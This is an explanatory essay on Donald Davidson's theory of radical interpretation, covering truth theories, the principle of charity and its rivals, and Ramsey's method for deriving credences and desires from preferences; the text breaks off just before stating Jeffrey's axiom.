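# Davidson's radical interpretation: how beliefs are read off behaviour, and how far the method reaches

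## The problem of interpreting a speaker from scratch

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone means, believes and wants without prior knowledge of any of the three. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) built a theory of language and mind around it in essays he wrote from the 1960s until his death. He thought that the same problem arises, in a milder form, whenever one person understands another, and that explaining how anyone could solve it would show what beliefs and meanings are.

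Beliefs and desires are what philosophers call propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at something that can be true or false. Believing, hoping and fearing that it will rain are three attitudes towards one proposition. We use such attitudes all the time to explain what people do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on. The explanation needs both the desire, which gives the person a reason to act, and the belief, which explains why they choose the switch over the doorknob.

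Attitudes are also finely divided. Galileo believed that the Earth moves, but he had no belief that Donald Davidson's home planet moves, even though it is the same planet, because he died centuries before Davidson was born. It is hard to see how gestures or movements alone could mark such a fine difference. Davidson (2004), in the posthumous essay collection *Problems of Rationality*, held that we generally learn exactly what a person believes or wants only by interpreting what they say.

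So the interpreter needs to understand the speaker's language. Davidson's radical interpreter starts with no dictionary, no bilingual friend, and no list of the speaker's beliefs or intentions. The last restriction matters most because if we explained a sentence's meaning by the speaker's detailed intentions, we would be relying on evidence as subtle and as hard to get as the meaning itself.

### Quine's radical translation

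Davidson took the problem from his teacher, W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a linguist facing a speaker of an unknown language. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version of the case. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist's first guess is "Lo, a rabbit", since that is what she would have said herself. Suppose she has already worked out that "Evet" signals yes and "York" signals no. To test her guess, she points to a second rabbit, of another colour, and asks "Gavagai?" The speaker answers "Evet". When she asks again with an owl in view, the speaker answers "York".

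Quine allowed only this kind of assent and dissent as evidence. He defined a sentence's stimulus meaning as the set of sensory stimulations, such as patterns of light striking the eye, that would prompt a speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. He used stimulations rather than objects such as rabbits because, according to natural science, information about the world reaches us only through our sensory receptors. The linguist looks for sentences of her own with the same stimulus meaning as the speaker's, and produces a translation manual that pairs the speaker's sentences with hers.

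Davidson kept the setting but changed what the inquirer produces. A manual that pairs sentences is not enough for someone to know what the sentences mean. I could learn from a reliable manual that a Finnish sentence translates a Hungarian one and still understand neither. Davidson's interpreter therefore states truth conditions. She uses a sentence of her own to describe the situation in which the speaker's sentence would be true, so she relates the speaker's sentence to rabbits or rain rather than to another sentence.

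Davidson also moved the evidence from the sense organs to the objects that speaker and interpreter share. A long causal chain runs from a lion, through light and nerve cells, to a person's belief about the lion, and Davidson pointed out that one could pick any link as the thing the belief is about. Two people looking at the same lion do not share incoming light or nerve firings, so the nearest cause they have in common is the lion. Davidson accepted that this approach works only if the two creatures sort the world in similar ways.

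Third, Davidson changed the evidence by replacing Quine's assent with the closely related attitude of holding true. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, defines this attitude by saying that a speaker holds a sentence true if and only if the speaker believes the sentence to be true. Holding true is itself a state of mind, so Davidson was not trying to construct beliefs from physical movements alone. He chose it because an observer can detect it while knowing nothing else about what the speaker means or believes. For example, I can see that a congregation accepts the words it is reciting even if I don't know the language.

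Holding true is harder to observe than this suggests. Actors, liars and people telling jokes utter sentences they do not hold true, and Davidson came to think that nobody can identify the attitude without assuming a good deal about the speaker's purposes. Partly for that reason, his later theory starts instead from preferring true, which is wanting one sentence rather than another to be true.

### Why belief and meaning cannot be found one at a time

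Davidson's 1973 essay *Radical Interpretation* begins with a man called Kurt who utters the German words "Es regnet" (Eelink 2014, *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*). Davidson asks what an interpreter could know that would let her understand Kurt, and how she could come to know it.

Suppose the interpreter has established that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true. He is standing at a window, and water is running down the glass from a garden sprinkler that he cannot see. The sentence might mean that it is raining, in which case Kurt is mistaken, or that there is water on the window, in which case he is right. The interpreter could work out what the sentence meant if she knew what Kurt believed, or what he believed if she knew what the sentence meant, but she knows neither.

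The problem is general, because whether a person holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what the person believes. Davidson called this attitude a "vector of two forces" in a 1974 paper quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. Elsewhere he wrote that "sentence held true plus interpretation equals belief". The interpreter observes only which sentences the speaker holds true, and many combinations of interpretation and belief are consistent with that evidence.

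Settling the meanings first and reading off the beliefs afterwards does not help, since what a sentence means depends partly on which belief the speaker uses it to express. The interpreter can instead make an assumption about one of the unknowns and see how well it works over many cases. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe Davidson as holding belief constant and solving for meaning. His assumption is the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find the speaker largely rational and largely right about plain matters.

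### From observed assents to a truth condition

With that assumption the interpreter can make a start on Kurt. Her reasoning has three stages, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for "Gavagai" and which run in the same way for "Es regnet":

1. Kurt belongs to a community of German speakers, he holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near Kurt on Saturday at noon.
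2. Any German speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.
3. "Es regnet" is true, when a German speaker utters it at a given time, if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time.

The step from the first statement to the second is ordinary generalisation. It takes many observations, and dry days matter as much as wet ones, because the interpreter needs evidence that speakers stop holding the sentence true when the rain stops. The fit will never be perfect, because people sleep through showers and mistake sprinklers for rain. As Ludwig notes, such correlations hold only under suitable background conditions.

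The second statement is about what speakers accept, while the third is about what is true. Further observations alone could not take the interpreter from one to the other, since a whole community might accept a sentence in the wrong circumstances. She also has to assume that German speakers are usually right about whether it is raining near them, so her conclusion is tentative. Davidson's own example was "The coffee is ready". An interpreter notices that a speaker accepts this sentence when the coffee is ready and rejects it when it is not. She concludes that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready, but may revise this as she learns about the speaker's other sentences.

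The interpreter relies heavily on those other sentences. If a speaker who accepts two sentences joined by "und" always accepts each of them separately, then "und" very probably means "and". It also helps to know which sentences the speaker treats as evidence for others. Suppose a learner looks at a bull and says "That's a cow". She may have misapplied the idea of a cow, or she may be correctly applying a wider idea that covers bulls as well. Davidson thought that her use of this one sentence could not settle which. But the interpreter can also find out when she accepts "That's an udder", and whether she treats an udder as a reason for saying "cow". If she does, the remark about the bull was probably a mistake.

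### Truth theories

Kurt can produce and understand an unlimited number of German sentences, most of which nobody will ever observe him using, so the interpreter cannot interpret them one at a time. In *Truth and Meaning* (1967), Davidson started from the requirement that a theory of meaning explain "how the meanings of sentences depend upon the meanings of words". To do this he used a truth theory, a finite set of rules that yields, for every sentence of a language, the conditions under which it is true. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to construct such theories for the artificial languages of logic.

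A very small one for German needs only two axioms:

- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- A sentence that consists of a name followed by "ist weiss" is true if and only if the thing the name refers to is white.

By the second axiom, the sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if the thing that "Schnee" refers to is white. By the first axiom, that thing is snow. Therefore "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

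The result looks trivial to anyone who knows both languages, but its derivation is important because it uses rules about the parts of the sentence that also apply to other sentences. If we add an axiom for "Gras", we can derive the truth condition of "Gras ist weiss" without any further axioms. If we add an axiom that two sentences joined by "und" form a true sentence if and only if both are true, we can derive the truth conditions of infinitely many sentences built from two or three words.

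Tarski had a simple test for whether such a theory was correct. The sentence on the right-hand side had to translate the sentence that the theory was describing. Davidson could not use this test, because translation was among the things he wanted to explain. He therefore asked at first only that the derived statements be true, and this let in some unwelcome company:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.

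This statement is true, because "if and only if" requires only that both sides be true or both be false, and here both are true. But it would badly mislead someone who learned German from it.

Davidson's answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that nobody tests such a statement alone, since it has to be derived from axioms. A theory that produced it might take "Schnee" to refer to grass and "ist weiss" to apply to green things. It would then count "Das ist Schnee" ("That is snow") as true when the speaker points at a lawn, and German speakers would soon refute the theory. Davidson added that the derived statements should have the force of laws, and so hold even in circumstances that never arise. If snow were black, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false even if grass were still green.

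That rules out the grass example, but critics in the 1970s, including John Foster, found a harder case. Ludwig illustrates it with an axiom on which a sentence ending in "ist weiss" is true if and only if the thing named is white and the earth moves. Because the earth does move, the theory gives the right truth value for a sentence about any object that anyone could point to. The sentence would still be true if the earth stood still, which counts against this axiom, but a critic can replace "the earth moves" with "2 + 2 = 4", which is true in all circumstances. Ludwig concludes that even a lawlike truth theory may fail to give meanings, and he doubts that choosing the simplest one would guarantee success.

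I think the objection is sound against the claim that true and lawlike truth conditions are enough, but it does less damage to the larger project. When Kurt calls snow white, nothing he does gives us reason to credit him with a thought about arithmetic, so an interpreter who is trying to make sense of Kurt as well as his sentences has grounds for leaving the sum out. But those grounds come from the account of what he believes, so the truth theory is not enough by itself. To understand Kurt, an interpreter also has to know that the theory's right-hand sides interpret his words.

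### Finding out about beliefs and having them

One could accept all of this only as a method of discovery. On that modest view, we use interpretation to find out what someone believes, much as we use a thermometer to find out whether someone has a fever. A belief need not consist in anything an interpreter could say about it, just as a fever does not consist in the thermometer's reading.

Davidson held a stronger view, interpretationism, on which having beliefs and desires consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. Nobody needs to have actually done the interpreting, so a person may harbour a suspicion for years without ever showing it. But an interpreter who had all the relevant evidence would miss no fact about the suspicion. The two views differ when several interpretations explain a person's behaviour equally well. On the modest view, one of them may still be the right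 one, for reasons hidden from us. For Davidson, as *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, it is indeterminate which interpretation is correct, and this is not due to a shortage of evidence.

Davidson's case for the stronger claim starts from an argument of Quine's about language. We learn to speak by observing what other people say and when they say it, so what words mean must be recoverable from evidence open to everyone. This is a good argument that meaning cannot be wholly private, but it does not establish interpretationism, since someone could agree that behaviour reveals beliefs and still maintain that a belief is an inner state which causes the behaviour. Davidson also needs support from his account of rationality, and from the claim that we have no other idea of what beliefs "really" are that could show the best interpretation to be wrong.

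The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky both objected that field linguists do not study new languages the way Davidson's radical interpreter does, and that children do not learn to talk that way either. Davidson agreed. He wrote that his account was not meant to throw direct light on "how in real life we come to understand each other", and still less on how we acquire a first language. Real interpreters know far more than the radical interpreter does. They make many assumptions about what people want and are likely to say, and mostly notice them only when one turns out to be false. He also did not claim that speakers carry a truth theory in their heads. Knowing one would be enough to understand a speaker, but this leaves open how people actually do it.

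Davidson limited the interpreter's evidence to find out whether so little could be enough. An argument that this evidence could never settle what a speaker thinks would be highly relevant to that question, unlike discoveries about how children learn words, which do not bear on it directly.

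## The principle of charity and what a good interpretation optimises

The radical interpreter begins interpreting Kurt by assuming that he is usually right about whether it is raining near him, and that he does not believe at the same time that it is raining and that it is not. Davidson at first called both assumptions charity. He later separated them as the principles of correspondence and coherence, and Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, explains that they have different justifications. Davidson also came to think "charity" a misnomer, because an interpreter has to find sense in what people say in order to understand them, and so is not doing them a kindness.

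### Coherence and correspondence

An interpretation makes a speaker coherent to the extent that the beliefs it assigns are logically consistent and support one another, and that the speaker's actions are sensible ways of getting what the speaker wants if those beliefs are true.

Nobody meets this standard perfectly. The logician Gottlob Frege did not notice that his axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent, but Ludwig remarks that this does not show he was irrational, because the inconsistency was hard to discover. Consistency matters more for some attitudes than for others. Someone can want to spend the evening at home and also want to spend it at the theatre, but cannot sensibly plan to do both.

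The support that beliefs give one another also helps to fix what they are about. Ludwig's example is a woman who believes there is a gun in the desk drawer. We would not credit her with this belief unless we also took her to believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, that they have space inside, and so on. If we took away enough of these beliefs, we would have no reason to say she was thinking about a gun. On this view, called holism, an attitude has its content only through its relations to many other attitudes.

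An interpretation satisfies correspondence to the extent that the beliefs it assigns to a speaker about plainly observable matters are true. Ludwig finds three versions of the principle in Davidson's writings: that speakers mostly agree with their interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and that their beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true. He prefers the version about beliefs because only that version lets the interpreter work out what a belief or a sentence is about. If Kurt's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, and one of them comes and goes with the rain, then that belief is probably about rain.

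The interpreter has to judge what is true by her own beliefs, so she would also count Kurt as right wherever they shared a mistake. Davidson's answer, as *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes it, was that our most basic beliefs are about the objects and events that cause them. If rain usually causes a certain belief in Kurt, then it is the belief that it is raining, and he cannot be wrong about rain most of the time. He can still be wrong on a particular day, when a sprinkler causes the belief instead. Davidson later appealed to triangulation, in which two creatures respond to a shared object and to each other's responses, to settle which of a belief's many causes determines its content.

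### From counting truths to making sense

N. L. Wilson introduced the principle of charity in 1959 for a much narrower purpose, to explain how a name gets its reference. In his example, which Siantonas (2023) sets out, a man called Charles uses the name "Caesar" in five sentences. He says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused the Latin ablative absolute, and married Boudica. No individual in the universe fits all five sentences, but one man fits the first four and another fits the last. Wilson's rule was to choose whoever makes the largest number of Charles's statements true, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar and Charles is wrong about Boudica.

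Quine cited Wilson's principle in *Word and Object* but used it differently. He thought that if a translation manual makes a whole community assent to obvious contradictions, the translator has probably made a mistake. Siantonas compares this with David Hume's argument that false testimony is always more likely than a miracle, since in both cases we choose the less improbable of two improbable things. Quine's translator is therefore trying to avoid attributing absurd beliefs, rather than to attribute as many true ones as possible. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, also sees a deeper change. Wilson's rule was part of an account of what makes a name refer to something, whereas Quine's maxim reads like practical advice for discovering facts about meaning that don't depend on the maxim.

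Davidson extended Wilson's ambition from names to whole languages, and to beliefs as well as words. In Davidson (1974), *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the interpreter counts speakers right only as far as possible, because she must also consider how simple her theory is, how the speaker's society may have shaped their opinions, and which errors she can explain.

This last allowance changes the interpreter's aim. Davidson wrote in the same paper that we make the most sense of others when we interpret "in a way that optimizes agreement", and by the 1980s he was asking for the right sort of agreement rather than the greatest amount. The interpreter tries to optimise the speaker's intelligibility, and attributing a mistake to the speaker can improve it. Kurt cannot see the sprinkler, so an interpreter who credited him with the true belief that a sprinkler was wetting the window would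 then have to explain how he knew.

There is also a mathematical reason not to simply count true beliefs. Jackman points out that a person who accepts a claim is committed to its infinitely many consequences. Suppose Charles believes John has exactly three dogs. He is then committed to John's having more than one dog, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. If John has three dogs, all of these are true. If John has only two, Charles's original belief and "more than two" are false, but "fewer than four", "fewer than five" and the rest of that infinite list are still true. Either way, Charles is committed to infinitely many truths, so a count cannot favour one interpretation over the other.

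Jackman's solution is to weigh commitments instead of counting them. One commitment is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep the first and give up the second on learning that one of them was false. The best interpretation then makes the most entrenched consistent set of commitments true. These weights need not form a ranking, because someone might be disposed to keep A over B, B over C, and C over A. Jackman accepts that the weight of each commitment may then be indeterminate.

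Giving more weight to entrenched beliefs also helps with a case that looks bad for charity. Suppose a man walking through a city often feels drops from air conditioners and says "It's raining". We could make these remarks true by taking his word "rain" to include drips from air conditioners. But if he looked up and saw the machine, he would presumably withdraw the remark and go on believing that rain falls from clouds. His belief about clouds is more entrenched, so the better interpretation keeps the usual meaning of "rain" and treats the remarks as mistakes.

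### Davidson's rules of weight

Entrenchment depends on what the speaker would give up. In his 1980 essay *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson approached the matter from the interpreter's side, by asking where agreement most needs to be taken for granted. He put logic first. The interpreter has to project her own logic onto the speaker and assume that the speaker's beliefs are consistent, at least up to a point. This is enough to identify words such as "and" and "not", but it cannot show which word means "rain". For the rest of the language, Davidson gave three general rules:

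- Agreement about laws and regularities usually matters more than agreement about particular cases.
- Agreement about what anyone can openly observe matters more than agreement about what is hidden, inferred or badly observed.
- The interpreter should preserve a speaker's view of what is evidence for what, especially where that view comes close to fixing the meaning of a word.

Suppose a passenger on a ship points at a low cloud on the horizon and says "That's an island". The interpreter could make this true by taking "island" to cover low clouds. But the passenger also accepts "Islands stay where they are" and "You can land on an island", which would then be false. The remark concerns a single thing that the passenger can barely see, so by the first two rules the interpreter should keep the general sentences true and count the remark as an error. The third rule supports this choice if the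 passenger would treat the thing's drifting away as a reason to stop calling it an island.

The rules do not fix how much weight one kind of agreement has against another. For instance, they do not settle what an interpreter should do when she can count a speaker right in a general belief about something hidden only by counting him wrong about a particular thing in plain view. Davidson was unsure how definite the rules could be made, since making them definite would mean codifying our whole practice of forming beliefs on evidence. He was more hopeful about evidential support. An interpreter who knew a speaker's credences, or degrees of belief, could watch how a change of confidence in one sentence went along with changes in others. Davidson proposed to derive these credences from preferences.

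### The ketch and the yawl

Davidson's best-known example of an interpreter choosing between an error and an unfamiliar meaning involves two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl. Both have two masts, with the smaller one towards the back. The smaller mast stands in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind the post on a yawl. You are watching a ketch sail by when your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl."

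Your friend may have misjudged where the small mast is and formed a false belief about the boat, or he may have seen the boat well and use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Davidson thought the second explanation more plausible if your friend has good eyesight and a clear line of sight. This agrees with his later rule about observable matters, because people seldom misjudge the position of a mast in plain view. If the boat were far off in a haze, your friend would more likely have misjudged the mast.

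You can also ask your friend where the small mast stands. If he says it is behind the rudder post, he has misjudged the boat and may use the word just as you do. If he says it is in front, he has seen the boat correctly, and you need to hear him talk about other boats. If he calls every ketch a yawl and every yawl a ketch, he has probably swapped the two words. If he calls every two-masted boat a yawl, he uses the word more broadly than you do. Or he might agree that a yawl's small mast stands behind the rudder post, look again, and take back what he said. In that case he knew the word and saw the boat correctly, but didn't connect the two.

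Davidson thought that we need the concept of belief to explain people because of cases like this one. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes his summary: "Error is what gives belief its point." As long as the interpreter agrees with the speaker, she can match his sentences directly with the world and hardly needs to mention his beliefs. She has to attribute a false belief to him when reinterpreting his words would no longer make sense of him.

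An argument by Tyler Burge, which Jackman discusses, makes the verdict on the yawl less secure. A patient says that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, but we could interpret his remark as true by supposing that he uses "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments. Burge held that we would normally take him to be mistaken about arthritis, because what he means depends on how his community uses the word. Similarly, if your friend wants to speak as sailors do and would accept a sailor's correction, we have some reason to say that he had a false belief about what yawls are, even though he saw the mast correctly.

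Charity alone does not settle this. Davidson wrote that when others think differently from us, no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to place the difference in their beliefs rather than in their concepts. Your friend's willingness to accept correction is still evidence, and an interpreter who ignored it would leave out part of his behaviour. But two interpreters could take account of it in different ways and make equally good sense of him.

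### The principle of humanity

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed an alternative to the principle of charity, called the principle of humanity. A summary from Lander University describes it as the assumption that other people's beliefs relate to reality in much the same way as our own. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, we should attribute to a person the attitudes we suppose we would have in that person's circumstances.

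The case of Kurt at his window shows how this differs from counting truths. Suppose the interpreter has heard him say "Es regnet" only this once. If she wants to make as many of his sentences true as possible, she will take it to mean that there is water on the window. If she follows the principle of humanity, she will ask what she would think if she saw water running down the glass with no sprinkler in view. She would think it was raining, so she will take Kurt to have said so, and to be wrong. This is the better interpretation, but Davidson's charity also leads to it once it allows for explicable error, so the case counts much more against Wilson's rule than against Davidson's.

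The principle of humanity and Davidson's principle of charity lead to different interpretations of someone who has been deceived for a whole lifetime. One example is a brain that has always been in a vat, where a computer gives it experiences like those of ordinary human life. If we follow humanity and imagine ourselves in its place, we will probably say that it wrongly believes it is surrounded by trees and houses. On Davidson's view, the usual causes of its basic beliefs determine what they are about. Those causes are states of the computer, so the beliefs are about the computer and may well be mostly true. Siantonas finds it more natural to say that the brain is widely mistaken. His own theory has this result, which he counts in its favour.

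In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn uses the same point to argue against charity. He argues that if beliefs were mostly true by nature, traditional doubts about whether the external world exists could not arise, which he considers absurd. Davidson accepted this conclusion and held that such sweeping doubts are unintelligible. The principle of humanity cannot settle the disagreement, because anyone who asks "What would I believe if I were in the vat?" must already have a view about what determines the content of a belief.

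Other philosophers have suggested that interpreters should look for knowledge, or a disposition to gain it, rather than mere truth. Siantonas describes a man who sees rain on a screen that he takes for a window. The screen shows weather at random, but it happens to be raining outside, so his belief that it is raining is true only by luck. On Timothy Williamson's proposal, the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which that person knows the most, so a lucky belief like this does not count in an interpretation's favour. Siantonas argues that we make the best sense of people by interpreting them as well disposed to gain knowledge, whether or not they gain it in a given case. This explains why Kurt's error does not discredit him, since he formed his belief in a way that usually leads to knowledge about the weather.

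### The argument that all believers satisfy charity

So far charity has been a method for interpreters. Davidson made the further claim that nothing could have beliefs at all without being largely coherent and largely right about plain matters. His argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who has beliefs is interpretable by someone who starts from public evidence alone.
2. This evidence shows which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances, which settles neither what the sentences mean nor what the speaker believes.
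3. An interpreter can separate meaning from belief only by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are largely coherent and, on plain matters, largely true.
4. If this assumption were false of some speaker, the interpreter would get that speaker wrong and would have no other way to find the correct interpretation.

It follows that anyone who has beliefs has largely coherent ones, which are largely true on plain matters. (The argument applies only to speakers, but Davidson thought that only speakers have beliefs.)

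The example of Kurt illustrated the second premise. For the third, Davidson argued in 1974 that charity "is not an option". Until the interpreter has matched the speaker's sentences with her own, he wrote, "there are no mistakes to make", so she cannot check whether the speaker deserves charity before extending it. This is a good reason for an interpreter to proceed charitably, but it does not show that the speaker is mostly right. Similarly, a detective with a single witness may have to assume that the witness is honest even though the witness may be lying.

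McGinn denies that the interpreter needs to assume true beliefs. On his method, she first works out what the speaker perceives, then attributes beliefs and meanings. She could see that Kurt is facing a wet window, credit him with an experience of water on glass, and ask what someone with that experience would conclude. This seems to avoid correspondence. But she still has to assume that Kurt draws sensible conclusions from his experiences, so the method keeps much of coherence.

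The first premise is the most doubtful. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in a 1994 exchange with Davidson, denied that a language has to be open to radical interpretation. People may understand one another because they share a human nature, or because they already know a lot about human languages. Their language would then be public among its speakers, even if a stranger with only the radical interpreter's evidence could never work it out.

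Ludwig identifies the gap more exactly by comparing correspondence with the principle that nature is uniform, which we rely on whenever we infer the future from the past. As Hume pointed out, the success of such inferences cannot support the principle, since past success is a guide to the future only if nature is uniform. Similarly, Davidson cannot defend correspondence by pointing out that radical interpretation depends on it, unless he has an independent reason to think radical interpretation works for every speaker. In 1990 he offered one, writing that "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language". Ludwig replies that a language could be a means of communication if people with similar beliefs and powers of expression could interpret its speakers. Davidson needs the much stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret them in any circumstances.

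*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* reaches a similar conclusion after searching Davidson's writings. It finds little justification for his confidence that minds are interpretable, and argues that the justification it does find already depends on that confidence.

In his 1994 reply, Davidson said he had never claimed that radical interpretation must be possible. He had argued only that it is possible for natural languages, and he allowed that someone might have a private code that nobody else could break. This answers Fodor and Lepore but greatly weakens his argument. If some speakers may be beyond the reach of radical interpretation, the first premise does not hold of everyone who has beliefs, and neither does the conclusion. The argument then shows only that speakers whom a radical interpreter could understand are mostly right about plain matters. The case for coherence survives better,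 because it does not rest only on this argument. The woman with the gun in her drawer could not have her belief without many related ones, whether or not a stranger could find out about them.

Laurier, in *On the principle of charity and the sources of indeterminacy*, also doubts that mostly true belief follows from the principles of radical interpretation, except on a reading that makes the claim rather trivial. A trivial reading could arise because some beliefs are true whatever the world is like. For example, anyone who has the concept of red must believe that red is a colour and that no surface can be two colours all over at once. A person could have a great many such beliefs and still be wrong about every object in the room, so Davidson needs the claim to cover what people believe about the objects in front of them.

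### What kind of truth charity would be

Suppose charity does hold of everyone who has beliefs. Davidson thought this was a conceptual truth, knowable by reflecting on what we mean by "belief" and "meaning". But he also followed Quine in rejecting a sharp distinction between sentences true because of their meanings and sentences true because of how the world is. Without that distinction, it is hard for him to say why empirical evidence could not count against charity.

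One alternative is to treat charity as a discovery about the nature of belief, like the discovery that water is H2O. It took evidence to find out what water is made of, but many philosophers think that nothing could be water without being H2O. Likewise, we might learn from experience that charity holds of any possible believer. A weaker alternative is that charity is a law of psychology, true of all creatures with minds like ours. Our intuitions seem to support only the weaker view. We find it very hard to imagine a person whose beliefs are nearly all false or incoherent, but this may be because we have only ever met one kind of mind. A psychological law would be enough to justify interpreters in relying on charity, but not enough for interpretationism, which is about what having beliefs consists in.

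The difference also affects how much a counterexample matters, because practical advice can have exceptions, but a principle that determines what words mean cannot get the meanings wrong. Pagin raises a possible counterexample in *Radical Interpretation and Pragmatic Enrichment*. Speakers often hold a sentence true because they believe something more specific than it says. A woman who turns down lunch by saying "I've eaten" believes that she has eaten recently, although on one common view the sentence says only that she has eaten at some time in the past. An interpreter who matches the sentence with the circumstances in which she accepts it may conclude that it means "I have eaten recently". Pagin worries that the link between holding a sentence true and what it means may be too loose for charity to confirm the right interpretation. Other sentences can help in this example. If the woman also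 accepts "I've eaten snails" twenty years after she last ate any, then "I've eaten" probably doesn't refer to recent meals, and the interpreter has to explain her remark about lunch in some other way.

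## Deriving beliefs and desires from preferences

So far the interpreter has worked mainly from the sentences a speaker holds true, but Davidson came to think that she also needs the speaker's credences. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, quotes his example of a speaker with one sentence that seems to mean "there is a patter on the roof" and another that seems to mean "it is raining". If these guesses are right, greater confidence in the first sentence should raise the speaker's confidence in the second. An interpreter who knows only which sentences the speaker accepts will often miss this change.

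Credences are no easier to observe than meanings. They affect what people choose, but so do desires. Suppose Kurt carries an umbrella to work, and carrying it has a disutility of 1 for him. He might think the chance of rain is one in ten and assign a soaking a disutility of 20, or think the chance is one in two and assign it a disutility of 4. Either way, going without the umbrella has an expected disutility of 2, so he does better to take it. His choice shows that his credence in rain multiplied by the disutility of a soaking is more than 1, but not what either number is.

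### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931, after his death. He used preferences alone to find a proposition that the agent considers as likely to be true as false, then used it to measure the agent's desires and other beliefs.

The proposition has to be ethically neutral, which means that the agent does not care in itself whether it is true. For most people, the proposition that a certain coin will land heads is neutral in this sense. Suppose that Kurt would rather have a horse than a book, and that someone offers him a choice between two bets:

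- He gets the horse if the coin lands heads and the book if it lands tails.
- He gets the book if the coin lands heads and the horse if it lands tails.

If Kurt thought heads more likely, he would prefer the first bet, and if he thought tails more likely, he would prefer the second. If he is indifferent, his credence in heads must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the algebra. Let c be Kurt's credence in heads, and let "des" stand for desirability. His indifference means that

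c × des(horse) + (1 − c) × des(book) = c × des(book) + (1 − c) × des(horse).

This simplifies to (2c − 1) × (des(horse) − des(book)) = 0. Kurt values the horse and the book differently, so the second bracket is not zero. Therefore 2c − 1 must be zero, and c is 1/2. The derivation needs neutrality because otherwise a horse that came with heads would be worth more or less to Kurt than one that came with tails, and the terms would not cancel.

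We can now use the coin to measure desirabilities. We assign the book a desirability of 0 and the horse 100. If Kurt is indifferent between getting a bicycle for certain and tossing the coin for the horse or the book, the bicycle lies halfway between them, at 50. If he is indifferent between a coat and a toss for the bicycle or the book, the coat is at 25. Further halving makes the scale as fine as we like. The 0 and 100 are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of the same kind of scale.

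Once Ramsey had measured the desirabilities, he could measure any other credence. Suppose Kurt is indifferent between getting the coat for certain and a bet that gives him the horse if the town hall is older than the church and the book if it is not. The bet, like the coat, is then worth 25 to him. Its value is also 100 times his credence that the town hall is older, so that credence is 1/4.

This works only if Kurt's preferences follow a certain pattern. If he preferred the horse to the bicycle, the bicycle to the book and the book to the horse, we could not assign desirabilities that fit his preferences. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain rules can be described by credences and desirabilities. Davidson regarded Ramsey's rules as part of what it is to be rational. Someone who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that the person would accept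 but that together lose money whatever happens. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott considers Ramsey's theorem somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that doesn't need neutral propositions.

### Three unknowns

Davidson admired Ramsey's method because it measures credence and desirability together, without requiring prior knowledge of either. But an experimenter has to describe the bets to Kurt, and she assumes that he understands her words as she does. A radical interpreter cannot assume this, since she is also trying to find out what Kurt means.

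Bets make the difficulty worse. Kurt must believe that the fall of the coin will decide whether he gets the horse, and the interpreter could hardly tell that he believes this until she understood much of his language. The thought of the horse must also not affect how likely he thinks heads is. An experimenter can look for situations where these conditions are likely to hold, but an interpreter has to make sense of all of Kurt's attitudes, including those about things he cares about deeply.

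So Davidson could not measure credences first and work out meanings afterwards. He also could not start with meanings, because the interpreter needs credences to see what a speaker counts as evidence for what. He therefore looked for one attitude that depends on meaning, credence and desirability, and that an observer can detect without knowing any of them. He chose the attitude of preferring true.

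Suppose Kurt prefers the truth of "Am Samstag schneit es" to the truth of "Am Samstag regnet es". His preference depends on what the sentences mean to him, how much he values snow and rain, and what he expects to come with each. The interpreter can record this preference without knowing that the sentences are about the weather on Saturday. In *What Thought Requires*, Davidson adds that preferring true relates an agent to two sentences however we describe them. If the sentence Kurt prefers is also the first sentence in his notebook, he prefers the first sentence in his notebook. Belief is different, as Galileo's belief about the Earth showed. So the evidence does not already contain the fine distinctions the interpreter hopes to draw.

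It is less clear how she could collect this evidence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, find it puzzling how an observer could tell whether someone picks a sentence because they want it to be true or because they believe it is. Davidson's general answer was that an interpreter who used the wrong test would end up with nothing intelligible. Whether that answer works here depends on how desirabilities behave.

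### Jeffrey's axiom

Davidson took his account of desirability from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* came out in 1965. Jeffrey did without bets. He assigned both credences and desirabilities to propositions, so that the same proposition can be more or less likely and more or less welcome. Davidson put sentences in place of propositions. If we write prob(s) for the agent's credence in a sentence s, and des(s) for its desirability, Jeffrey's central axiom becomes:

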